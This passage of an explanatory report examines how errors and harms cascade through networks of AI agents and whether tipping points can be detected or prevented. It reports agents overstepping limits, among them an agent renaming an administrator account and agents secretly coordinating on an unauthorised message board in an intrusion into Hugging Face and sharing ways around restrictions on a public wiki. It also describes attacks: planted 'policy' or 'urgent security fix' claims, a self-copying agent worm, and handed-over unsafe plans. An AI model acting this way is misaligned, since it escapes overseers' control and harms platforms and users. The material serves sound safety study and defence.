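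The evaluation group METR instead measures tasks by how long they take a person. Wang and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Chen and colleagues accept the measurements but caution that the trend may not hold for messier work outside benchmarks.

At the task length METR measures, an agent still fails half the time. Longer runs also give it more time to change shared files or contact other agents before a person checks its work.

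### A reproduction number for agents

When one agent's output becomes another's input, an error can spread like an infection. Here, an agent counts as infected if its work relies on a particular false claim. The reproduction number, which is the loop gain of a contagion, is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects when no others are infected yet.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derive a threshold for this kind of spread. While few agents have the error, the number of cases is multiplied in each round of messages by

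1 − δ + β × ρ(A)

- β is the chance that an agent picks up the error from one infected agent whose messages it reads.
- δ is the chance that an infected agent drops the error.
- ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its connections can amplify a signal. If every agent reads the messages of d others, it equals d.

The error spreads if the reproduction number, R = β × ρ(A) / δ, is greater than 1.

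Suppose each agent reads three others every round and has a 10% chance of picking up an error from each one that has it. An agent with the error then passes it to an average of 0.3 others per round. If agents take two rounds on average to correct the error, each passes it to 0.6 others in total (R = 0.6), and the error dies out. If they take five rounds, with the same chance of picking it up, R is 1.5 and the error spreads.

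The formula can also miss a complete failure. When agents work in a line and each reads only the previous agent's output, the spectral radius is zero, so the formula predicts no sustained growth. An error by the first agent can still pass down the line and spoil the final result. This is a serious accident for whoever needed the result, but not a runaway process, because the error stops spreading at the last agent.

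### Planted errors in teams of agents

Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and tracked which agents relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent relied on the notice by the end. Some of these teams included an agent whose job was to review the work.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it entered. In two frameworks with one central agent and several workers, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent, while an error planted in a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

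The researchers estimated an agent's chance of dropping the error at between zero and 2.5% a round by fitting their model to the results. Even at 2.5%, an agent would keep the error for 40 rounds on average. These teams were so far above the threshold that the experiments provide little evidence about what happens near it.

The result also depended on agents having good reason to trust the error, because the notice was part of the first agent's system-level instructions. In separate tests, the researchers inserted false claims as ordinary messages. An unsupported claim corrupted the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in most settings. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, the figure rose above 75% in five of the six frameworks.

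Xie and colleagues built a filter that checks messages as they pass between agents. It splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims already confirmed, and sends contradictions back for correction. The filter kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. In the formula, it lowers β and raises δ.

### How connections change the spread

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, measured new cases more directly by connecting six copies of one model, giving one a false claim, and counting how many of its neighbours adopted it. On a third of the tasks, they then let the exchange continue to see how far the claim spread.

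| Neighbours per agent | New cases caused by the first agent | Share of the other five agents finally infected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

A third of exposed agents adopted the claim in every arrangement, so the number of new cases caused by each agent that adopted it rose in proportion to its number of neighbours, passing 1 somewhere between two and four neighbours.

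Yet the claim didn't spread to most of the group. The first agent has five neighbours, so it exposes everyone at once, and infecting 1.67 of them amounts to 33%. The final share was also 33%, which suggests that hardly any agents that resisted the first message accepted the claim later. The reproduction number applies when there is a steady supply of agents that haven't seen the claim. A team of six runs out of them almost immediately, so a network of thousands could behave very differently.

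Adding connections between agents doesn't always increase the danger. If each agent can send only a fixed amount of information and divides it among its neighbours, every extra connection weakens the others. Niu and colleagues prove that the threshold then doesn't depend on how densely the agents are connected.

Connections also help agents get things right. In one of the paper's examples, each agent's own answer is correct 65% of the time, and an agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours'. It needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. If agents adopt two-thirds of the errors that reach them, the reproduction number with 16 neighbours is 1.28, so any network that reaches 90% accuracy also lets errors spread. If they adopt one-third, it is 0.64, and a network can reach 90% accuracy without letting errors spread. The calculation assumes that agents make mistakes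 independently, which may not be true of copies of the same model.

Extra routes can also keep work going when messages are faulty. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which researchers deliberately corrupted messages between agents. Teams with a flat structure still completed 53% of their tasks, compared with about 3% for chains and hierarchies.

### A chain in which errors shrank

Experiments that plant one false claim and follow it can show how far an error travels, but they show less about what a team of agents does to the ordinary mistakes in its work. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, instead scored whole responses by splitting each one into separate factual claims and rating how poorly the evidence supported each claim. The average rating can rise or fall as one agent revises another's work, so the measure can show errors shrinking as well as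 growing.

In chains of three agents, the error score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. The final score was 64.4% of the first, a reduction of roughly 20% at each handover.

But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, possibly because later agents made the text vaguer or dropped details, which can remove an unsupported claim without adding a correct one. The final answers were better by one measure and worse by the other, but neither measure shows errors multiplying.

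Differences in setup help explain why these results differ from Xie and colleagues'. Jamshidi and colleagues asked agents to improve a response to a question they could see, while Xie and colleagues planted an error in instructions the agents had no obvious reason to doubt. A team of agents can remove many ordinary mistakes and still spread one that looks official. Neither result gives a loop gain that applies to agents in general.

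### A projected outbreak

An attacker could design an attack that copies itself from agent to agent, as a computer worm does. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested one in an isolated network and used the results to project what might happen among 40,000 agents. The projection is a model, and nobody has observed such an outbreak.

The projection assumes that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle of interaction. At that contact rate, an infected agent initially causes 2.00 to 4.20 new cases per cycle, depending on the AI model behind it. The infection settles at 95% to 97% of the population if operators clean 5% of infected agents each cycle, and at 37% to 58% if they clean half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning alone can't prevent a widespread infection.

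The paper's own formula doesn't support such a general conclusion. If each infected agent causes C new cases per cycle, the infection dies out once operators clean more than C / (1 + C) of infected agents in each cycle. That threshold is 67% for a C of 2.00 and 81% for a C of 4.20, which are demanding but not impossible targets. For a much slower infection with a C of 1.05, it is 51%.

Cleaning can be much less effective when it happens after infected agents have already infected others. Suppose every infected agent passes the infection on before operators clean it, and operators can't detect new cases until the following cycle. With a C of 1.05, 100 infected agents produce 105 new ones. Even if operators clean all of the original 100, they start the next cycle with 105 and the one after with about 110, and the number doubles about every 14 cycles. To stop the spread, operators would have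 to catch cases sooner or reduce the number of agents each case infects.

The projected numbers are probably too high for real networks, because they come from a model in which all agents are equally connected and from success rates in a controlled test. Zhang and colleagues accept that an infection would spread more slowly and fail more often outside the laboratory, where human observers might step in and many agents have different settings. They argue that the dependable solution is to prevent an infection from surviving an agent's restart.

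### From failed runs to lasting damage

Most of the failures described so far end when the run ends. If a team of agents agrees on a wrong answer, its operator can delete the conversation and start again. The loss may be large, but nothing remains to affect anyone else.

Restarting a run does not undo changes the agent has made to the outside world. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent changed the name of the administrator account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. An operator could easily restart the task, but the company's user directory would still show the wrong name for that account until someone noticed and corrected it.

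Restarting can even add to the damage, because an agent that doesn't know whether a payment went through may send it again. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another, giving each request a unique key, so that the receiving system could recognise repeats, reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. This ordinary engineering fix works without making the agent any more reliable.

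In 92 of the study's 95 failed runs, no agent touched a shared system, so the runs provide almost no evidence about such systems. They do show that restoring an agent's own state to an earlier point isn't always enough. Restoring it to just before the error would have sufficed in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

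Damage lasts longer in some kinds of commons than in others. Shared code usually comes with a history of earlier versions, so people can undo a bad change once they find it. A package registry, a public library of code that other programs install, is harder to clean. If an agent publishes a faulty package and 50 projects install it, deleting the package from the registry leaves those 50 copies in use. Similarly, correcting a false entry in a public record doesn't undo what people have already done because of it.

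This damage is a cascade only if it leads to more damage of the same kind. Agents working on those 50 projects might copy the fault into new packages, which other agents then install. The number of new faulty packages would keep growing only if each one led to more than one other on average. ChainSWE shows that bad code can cause further failures within one project, but it doesn't measure spread between projects.

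### Many agents sharing one resource

Agents can also harm a commons without making any factual mistake. Suppose 100 people share a service that can handle 1,000 requests an hour, and each has an agent that sends 20 an hour because extra requests are free for its user. Together they overload the service, even though each agent does what its user wants. A single agent working for all 100 people could ration the requests. As with satellites, separate interests are a reason to expect overuse, but overuse alone doesn't create a tipping point.

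Teams of agents may also be worse than single agents at catching problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) studied why agents in a team can act less safely than one agent alone on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it to someone else. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help.

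### Agents that coordinated without permission

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published accounts. The agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange information and coordinate. Investigators from METR and Redwood, an AI safety research group, counted roughly 1,200 participants on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined in the attack. OpenAI said the main driver was an internal research model that used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks.

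In another incident, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on DSEWiki, a public wiki. In some, they exchanged answers to tasks or ways around restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used a public wiki as a message board.

These incidents show that agents can reach shared systems and act together there at scale, but not that the behaviour spread by contagion. Seven hundred agents might have joined an attack because each recruited others, in which case the reproduction number matters. They might equally have received similar tasks and found the same board independently, with no feedback. Wu and colleagues leave both explanations open. To distinguish them, investigators would need to know which messages each agent had read before it joined, not just how many agents took part.

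Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent will continue unsafe work that another agent has begun, which is one part of the contagion explanation. They built 20 scenarios and had a modified model write the unsafe beginnings. The tested agents caused harm in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they took over unsafe work. The latter rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers directly asked for the same harmful act.

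An agent that rarely starts a harmful plan may therefore still continue one it is handed, so testing agents one at a time from a clean start can miss the danger. If handovers in real use were as persuasive as those in the test, an unsafe plan would keep spreading once each affected agent passed it to more than about 1.1 others on average at the 95% rate, or 2.5 at the 40% rate. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the second agent passes the plan on, so nobody yet knows whether the chain would continue.

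They also looked for ways that supposedly separate agents could communicate. In one widely used test system, two environments meant to be isolated could exchange data under the default settings. Turning off the network connection stopped the exchange, so at least some of these routes are easy to block.

### Feedback, threshold and persistence in agent failures

**Self-reinforcing feedback** is better established for agents than for most of the other AI failures. Sinha and colleagues showed experimentally that errors can cause further errors, and Jin and colleagues found that agents' own changes make later bugs harder to fix. Between agents, the strength of the feedback varies widely. Errors from a trusted source spread through nearly whole teams, the first agent in Niu and colleagues' experiment caused between 0.67 and 1.67 new cases, and ordinary mistakes shrank in Jamshidi and colleagues'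 chains. All these measurements come from single agents or small teams, and none of the studies followed an error through a commons.

**Threshold behaviour.** In theory, there is a clear threshold at a reproduction number of 1, but it is less distinct in small groups. In simulations of 32 agents by Niu and colleagues, an error reached at least seven agents in about 5% of runs when the reproduction number was 0.64 and in about 20% when it was 1.20. The risk rose substantially, but without a sudden jump. A sharper change is more plausible in a network of many thousands of agents, where an error could keep spreading to new ones.

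**Persistence.** Xie and colleagues argue that false beliefs become harder to correct during a run as work builds on them, but their measure only counts the rounds affected before someone intervenes, which would rise with delay in any case. After the run, its operator can usually discard the error along with the conversation. On Abrams and colleagues' scale, that damage is reversible with intervention, and so are most changes to shared code. Faulty packages are practically difficult to reverse once many projects have installed them. A leak of private data may be effectively irreversible, even if it happened only once and involved a single agent, because nobody can make every reader delete their copy.

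## Whether a threshold can be detected before it is crossed

Nobody has measured where the thresholds lie for AI agents, training data or public knowledge, if they exist at all. Researchers who study lakes and the climate often have the same problem. Some of them watch how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances, because in some systems recovery slows as the system nears a threshold. They can look for this effect, called critical slowing down, without knowing where the threshold is.

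### How slowing down appears in data

Suppose that some quantity, such as the number of unreviewed edits on a wiki, fluctuates around a normal level. In the simplest model, each deviation from that level is a fraction of the last one plus a random disturbance:

x(t+1) = r × x(t) + noise

- x(t) is the deviation at step t.
- r is the fraction of a deviation that remains one step later. It is the loop gain of a small disturbance, so the normal state stops being stable when r reaches 1.
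- The noise is independent from step to step, with an average of zero and a variance of 1.

Multiplying a deviation by r multiplies its variance by r², and the noise then adds 1. Once the variance V stops changing, it satisfies V = r²V + 1, which gives V = 1/(1 − r²). The correlation between each value and the next, called the autocorrelation, equals r.

| r (also the autocorrelation) | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance |
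|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | About 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.98 | About 34 | 25 |

The random disturbances are equally large in every row, but the variance rises because new ones arrive before the old ones have faded. Someone who sees variance and autocorrelation rise together might therefore suspect that a threshold is near. But most of the rise comes late, since raising r from 0 to 0.5 increases the variance by only a third.

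Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, proposed that signals of this kind might work across many systems, including ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. The simplified knowledge-collapse model also produces such a signal. A 20% cut in the reward for learning raises its loop gain from 0.36 to 0.84, so random shocks of the same size would produce about three times as much variance. But each period could last years, so it might take a very long time to collect enough data to notice the increase.

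Analysts usually calculate the two statistics over a moving window of recent data. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) gives a minimum of 30 to 50 observations per window. Even with 50, an estimate of r is typically off by about 0.12 when the true value is 0.5. Fifty monthly observations would take just over four years to collect, slightly longer than ChatGPT has existed, and detecting a trend requires more than one window.

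### Experiments in which the warning worked

Some of the best evidence for these signals comes from experiments on whole lakes. *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* (Samarrai, 2017) describes one in Michigan. Researchers gradually added nutrients to two lakes and none to a third. In one lake, they stopped when their measurements passed limits set in advance, and the algae quickly declined. The other continued to receive nutrients and developed a large bloom. The system gave more than two weeks' warning.

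*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports an experiment in which researchers added top predators to a lake over three years. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the lake's food web finished changing.

In both experiments, the researchers knew which pressure was rising because they were applying it, and they had other lakes for comparison. People who monitor a real commons often have neither advantage.

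### Why past collapses can mislead

Researchers who can't run experiments often look back at systems that collapsed and check whether warning signals came first. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that this can mislead. They simulated populations that tend to die out below a certain size, and kept conditions constant so that no threshold was approaching. The 266 collapses they analyzed happened by chance, but those populations were more likely than the simulated populations in general to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand.

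A population that collapses by bad luck first falls far below its normal size. That run of losses can look like slow recovery, even though the population's ability to recover hasn't changed. If researchers study only populations that collapsed, they will count these cases as successful warnings. They can correct for this by including similar systems that survived.

The collapse itself also raises variance and autocorrelation, so a window that includes part of it will show a "warning" after the collapse has already begun. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* found that some studies in that field had not ensured that they calculated the signals only from data before the change.

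### Performance on real data

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 20 years of real-world applications and found that most early warnings performed well in most case studies. This evidence is weaker than it seems if researchers tended to choose systems they already knew had tipped, or were slower to publish failures.

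Tests that include stable systems have been less encouraging. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that didn't. Most indicators did no better than chance, even when the researchers chose the data cleaning that suited each method best. The best method combined data from several species and classified about 71% of yearly series correctly, but the margin of error included 50%.

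One version of a machine-learning detector caught 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but it also raised false alarms on 80% of the series with no approaching transition. If 5 of every 100 shared systems were near a threshold, a detector with these error rates would raise about 5 true alarms and 76 false ones. An alarm would therefore increase the chance that a system is near a threshold from 5% to only about 6%.

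O'Brien and colleagues also found that few lakes behaved as the theory describes. They studied two groups of plankton in each lake, and only 4 of the 18 groups showed the pattern of a critical transition, including signs of hysteresis. Several others changed abruptly in other ways.

A more recent test used ten beehives, five of which collapsed after an infestation of parasitic mites. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) examined whether temperature records could distinguish the hives that collapsed from those that survived. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, variance scored 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes. Autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38, respectively. Average temperature did best, at 0.57 and 0.66, though ten hives are too few to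 rank the indicators with confidence.

In Proverbio and colleagues' simulations of a colony nearing collapse, the warning signals took about 1,600 days to become statistically significant. A one-year record was too short to give a lasting signal, even with ten measurements a day.

Detecting a threshold before it is crossed has three separate requirements. First, the system must be able to undergo the kind of transition that is preceded by slower recovery from disturbances. Second, the available data must be good enough to reveal that slowing. Third, the signal must distinguish systems that will tip from those that won't. The hives met the first requirement in theory but largely failed the third.

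### Fast change and random shocks

Critical slowing down occurs when slow pressure weakens a system's ability to recover, but fast change can tip a system without changing its recovery rate.

Suppose moderators are learning to recognise AI-written submissions, and each month they close 20% of the gap between what they can recognise and what the latest models can write. If the models improve by 1 unit a month, the gap settles at 5 units. If they improve by 3 units a month, it heads towards 15. If moderation breaks down once the gap passes 10, it breaks down in the fifth month at the faster pace but never at the slower one, however good the models become. In both cases 80% of the gap carries over each month (r = 0.8), so neither variance nor autocorrelation around the trend gives any warning.

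Researchers don't entirely agree on whether tipping caused by fast change gives early warning. Abrams and colleagues and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes say that it produces no critical slowing down, while Dakos and colleagues say that it could show some early warning. Several people worked on both the Abrams and Dakos papers, so this may be a difference of emphasis. Either way, the absence of a signal would be poor evidence of safety when conditions are changing quickly.

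A random shock gives no warning either, because a single large blow can push a system over the threshold at any value of r. Random variation can also produce a false alarm. In the simple model, quadrupling the variance of the noise while r stays at 0.5 raises the total variance from 1.33 to 5.3, about the same as if r had risen to 0.9. Autocorrelation would stay at 0.5, so tracking it alongside variance can help identify the false alarm. However, disturbances that are correlated over time can raise autocorrelation too. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add that in some systems both variance and autocorrelation fall as the threshold nears.

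Fast change may be the more relevant case for AI. The share of web pages written by AI grew from almost zero to about a quarter in under four years, which can be less time than it takes to train an expert. Developers can also release a model to all their users in one day, which is closer to a shock than to slow pressure.

### Attempts on online platforms and AI models

A few studies have applied these or similar methods to digital systems. None of the three described here tested a warning signal on an online platform that actually collapsed.

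Kuehn, Martens and Romero (2013), in *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity*, analysed about 477 million Twitter messages from 2009. Variance and autocorrelation in the use of holiday hashtags rose before Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas. But people were using the hashtags more as each holiday approached, and counts usually vary more as they grow. The study shows that researchers can calculate these statistics for a platform, but not that they can use them to predict an event whose date nobody knows.

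*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) set a stricter test. Each detector had to raise false alarms in 3% to 7% of normal cases, so that none could look good just by raising more alarms. The data came from two episodes of stock market turmoil and a film recommendation system that Mullett replayed using old ratings. No detector qualified, including Mullett's own, which never raised an alarm. In the market data, the autocorrelation detector closest to qualifying raised alarms in 5 of 38 normal segments and only 1 of 16 that preceded trouble.

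Mullett's rule also rejects detectors that raise too few false alarms. In the recommender test, one pattern-matching detector gave false alarms for 1.4% of normal users and caught only 11% of the collapses, but an alarm from it would still have carried some information.

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) looked for early warnings of collapse in models trained repeatedly on their own output. The main indicator was entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its predictions over possible words. In five runs on short stories, the warning came a median of two generations before visible collapse, which Zhang defined as a lasting fivefold rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text).

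In one of these runs, Zhang also tested recovery directly by giving models from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 the same small amount of real data. The models from generations 6 and 8 recovered less well than the earlier two, which resembles slowing down. A larger amount restored all four to similar levels, so none had passed a point of no return.

The indicator was less reliable in Zhang's experiments with GPT-2, an older language model. With 10% real data in the training mix, entropy fell below half its starting value by the second generation, yet the model never collapsed. Without real data, entropy didn't fall that far until the fourth generation, when perplexity had already doubled. A warning set at half the starting entropy would therefore have been false in the first run and late in the second. Developers can at least repeat such experiments many times and include the runs that stay healthy,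 which avoids the bias Boettiger and Hastings described.

### What could be measured for AI

Four measurements look like plausible candidates for the commons that AI might damage.

| Indicator | Available record | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to clear a flood of bad submissions | Researchers could reconstruct it from Wikipedia's public edit history, which began in 2001 | Better filters, new rules, and floods that differ in size or difficulty |
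| Moderation backlog | Platforms can calculate it for as long as they have kept dated reports and decisions, but these logs are often private | Changes in staffing, automation, or what users report |
| Share of errors caught before reuse | The agent experiments described earlier give snapshots from laboratory tasks, not a series over time | Nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed, and tasks change |
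| New human contributions | Stack Overflow has more than 200 months of posts and Wikipedia about 300 months of edits, but only about 48 of those months follow ChatGPT's release | AI text that passes as human, older trends, and seasonal changes in activity |

The last of these has the longest record, but counting human contributions now depends on AI detectors. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes warn that changing the measuring instrument can create a false trend in variance or autocorrelation. Updating a detector could have the same effect, and so could a new model whose writing the detector misses.

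The time it takes to clear a backlog is the measure closest to the theory. Suppose moderators can review 100 submissions a day and 80 normally arrive. They have 20 reviews a day to spare, so 200 extra submissions take 10 days to clear. If 95 normally arrive, clearing them takes 40 days, if 99 arrive it takes 200 days, and if 100 arrive the backlog never clears.

The platform could get the same warning more simply by comparing daily arrivals with the number its moderators can handle. The slowing down also doesn't prove that there is a tipping point, because the backlog clears by itself if arrivals drop back to 80 a day. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) makes the general point that slowing down and sudden shifts can each happen without the other. A backlog would become a tipping point only if it caused its own further growth, for example by making overworked moderators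 quit.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend also estimating recovery directly, for example by making small deliberate disturbances, because changes in background noise affect these estimates less than they affect variance. The operator of a software registry could put 100 harmless but faulty test packages through its review process. If 50 were still undetected after one day and 25 after two, r would be 0.5. If the operator repeated the test a year later and 90 and 81 remained undetected, r would have risen to 0.9.

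Planting faults also lets the operator know how many errors there were to catch. But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and a new model released between two tests could flood the registry before the second test.

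## When to intervene if the threshold is unknown

A warning may come too late or not at all, so developers and governments may have to decide without one. If they act early, they may spend resources preventing something that would never have happened. If they wait, they may learn more but lose the chance to undo the damage.

### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied how to decide whether to develop a natural area when development would permanently destroy it. They showed that if people expect to learn more later, keeping the choice open has value in itself, even to a planner who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

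Suppose a valley could hold a dam worth 10. Left wild, the valley is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14, an average of 9, so someone who compares averages builds the dam. But if a year's study would reveal the true value, waiting yields a dam worth 10 half the time and a wild valley worth 14 the other half, an average of 12. Even if the delay reduces this by 1, waiting is better than building at once. Waiting has this advantage only because the valley can't be restored once it is flooded.

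The same reasoning supports much more caution about lasting AI damage, such as the loss of a generation of experts, than about a faulty model that its developer can retrain.

Restrictions can also be hard to undo. Companies that hold licences have a reason to defend a licensing system that keeps competitors out. Lifting a ban on AI advice doesn't reverse the harm to a patient who missed a correct diagnosis because of it. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) describes a current example. Many website owners block crawlers to keep their pages out of AI training data, and the blocks can also stop libraries and web archives. If a page changes or disappears before an archive copies it, the old version may be permanently lost.

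### When waiting is cheaper

Suppose acting early costs 10. If nobody acts, there is a 20% chance that the system approaches a threshold. A timely warning then allows a fix costing 15, and without one the loss is 100. If p is the chance that the warning comes in time, the average cost of waiting is

0.2 × [15p + 100(1 − p)] = 20 − 17p

Waiting is better than acting early only if p is above 10/17, or about 0.59. Changing one assumption changes the answer considerably.

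| Change to the example | Chance of a timely warning that makes waiting cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | Above 0.59 |
| 10% chance of approaching a threshold | Any chance above zero |
| 40% chance of approaching a threshold | Above 0.88 |
| Late fix costs 50 | None, even if the warning is certain |
| Early action refunds 6 if there was no threshold | Above 0.87 |

The cost of a late fix matters most for skills. Brookings (2026), a US think tank, argues for protecting the training of new experts before it fails, because repairing it afterwards will cost much more and fewer people will know how. This claim is an argument, not a measurement, but if it is right, even a perfect warning may not justify waiting. The refund in the last row shows that option value also applies to precautions, so a measure that people can cheaply reverse is worth taking on weaker evidence.

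The example assumes no false alarms. If the warning instead had the same error rates as the machine-learning detector in O'Brien and colleagues' lake study, and every alarm led to a fix costing 15, waiting would cost about 14 on average, more than acting at once. Nobody has measured these quantities for the AI failures, so the example can't show whether waiting is better in any real case. It does show that an argument for waiting needs either a low chance of a threshold or a reliable warning.

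### Who holds back when nobody knows the limit

A single planner could make this calculation, but a commons has many users, and each would prefer to leave the intervention to the others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people behave in this situation by having 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost about €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged personal contributions, but neither was binding.

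| What was uncertain | Average group pledge | Average group purchase | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15) | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce it. The players' incentives explain why. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and nine players have each bought 15, the tenth player decides whether the group reaches it. Buying another 15 chips costs that player €6, while falling short costs €15, so the player does better by buying them.

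If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the €0.05 payment, but the more expensive chips cost €1. Each chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the group does best if everybody buys all 20 chips, but each player does better by buying fewer.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then asked how precisely the players need to know the threshold. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95, net of the €0.05 payment. If the possible thresholds span w chips, one chip lowers the buyer's expected loss by €15/w, which exceeds €0.95 only if w is below about 15.8.

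The results fitted this prediction closely. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of ten groups were certain to avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group avoided the loss. The 2014 results for a known threshold and for the range from 100 to 200 match those of 2012 exactly, so the two papers may share some data.

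A warning can narrow the range of possible thresholds, but it may come when little time is left. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a ten-round game with 750 people in groups of five. Some groups expected a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it lay between 145 and 155. These groups gave much more after the warning, but only 36% of them reached 150 tokens, compared with 28% of groups that had expected a threshold between 100 and 200 from the start. Chance could explain that difference. Five players could give at most 100 tokens in the remaining rounds, so any group that had given less than 50 by halfway could no longer reach 150.

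Groups sometimes cooperate even when the threshold is uncertain, though. Of the groups that expected a threshold between 50 and 150 throughout, 80% gave at least 100 tokens. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people contribute more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

AI developers face a similar problem if restraint costs each of them money while everyone shares the benefit. A developer may believe that a threshold exists and still doubt that its own restraint would determine whether anyone crosses it. The gap between pledges and purchases is a reason not to rely on voluntary promises.

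AI developers are only loosely comparable to the students. There are only a few developers, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they can see some of what their rivals release, all of which could help them cooperate. But a developer that holds back may lose customers to its rivals, and the game didn't include that pressure.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that agreements should change countries' incentives because fear of a threshold isn't enough. The Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Technical standards can have the same effect if they become more useful as more countries adopt them, as rules on oil releases from tankers did. A government that controls access to a large market can put similar pressure on AI developers by making a safeguard a condition of selling there.

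### Four ways to interrupt a cascade

Interventions can reduce the new damage arriving from outside or lower the loop gain. Suppose 10 new units of damage arrive each round and the gain is 0.9. By the same sum as in the debris example, total damage settles at 100 units. Halving the new damage reduces this to 50, and so does lowering the gain to 0.8. If the gain is 1.1, damage grows without limit. Starting from zero, it passes 1,000 units in round 26, and halving the new damage only delays this to round 32. Removing a tenth of the damage each round before it can spread lowers the gain to 0.99, which stops the runaway growth, but damage still settles at 100 times each round's new damage.

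| Intervention | Effect below a threshold | Effect above it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting inflow, for example by rejecting AI text | Less damage | Delay |
| Raising removal, for example by moderation | Less damage | Stops growth if the gain falls below 1 |
| Limiting spread, for example by separating agents | Less damage | Stops growth if the gain falls below 1 |
| Keeping reserves, for example archives of older text | Faster repair | Lasting repair only once growth has stopped |

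A single tool can do more than one of these jobs. For example, a mark on AI text cuts inflow if a website uses it to reject submissions, and lowers the loop gain if a developer uses it to exclude that text from training data.

### Marking AI text at the source

The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, while older ones had until 2 December. That grace period, introduced by the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has ended, so the requirement now covers both old and new systems.

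Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. AI tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June with practical steps for complying. The Act also requires visible labels on deepfakes and on AI text published on matters of public interest.

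The duty does little about AI text already online. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, notes that material published before the rules took effect does not need a label. Most of the AI-written pages that Visokay and colleagues counted in August, which made up nearly a quarter of the web pages in their data, will therefore stay unlabeled.

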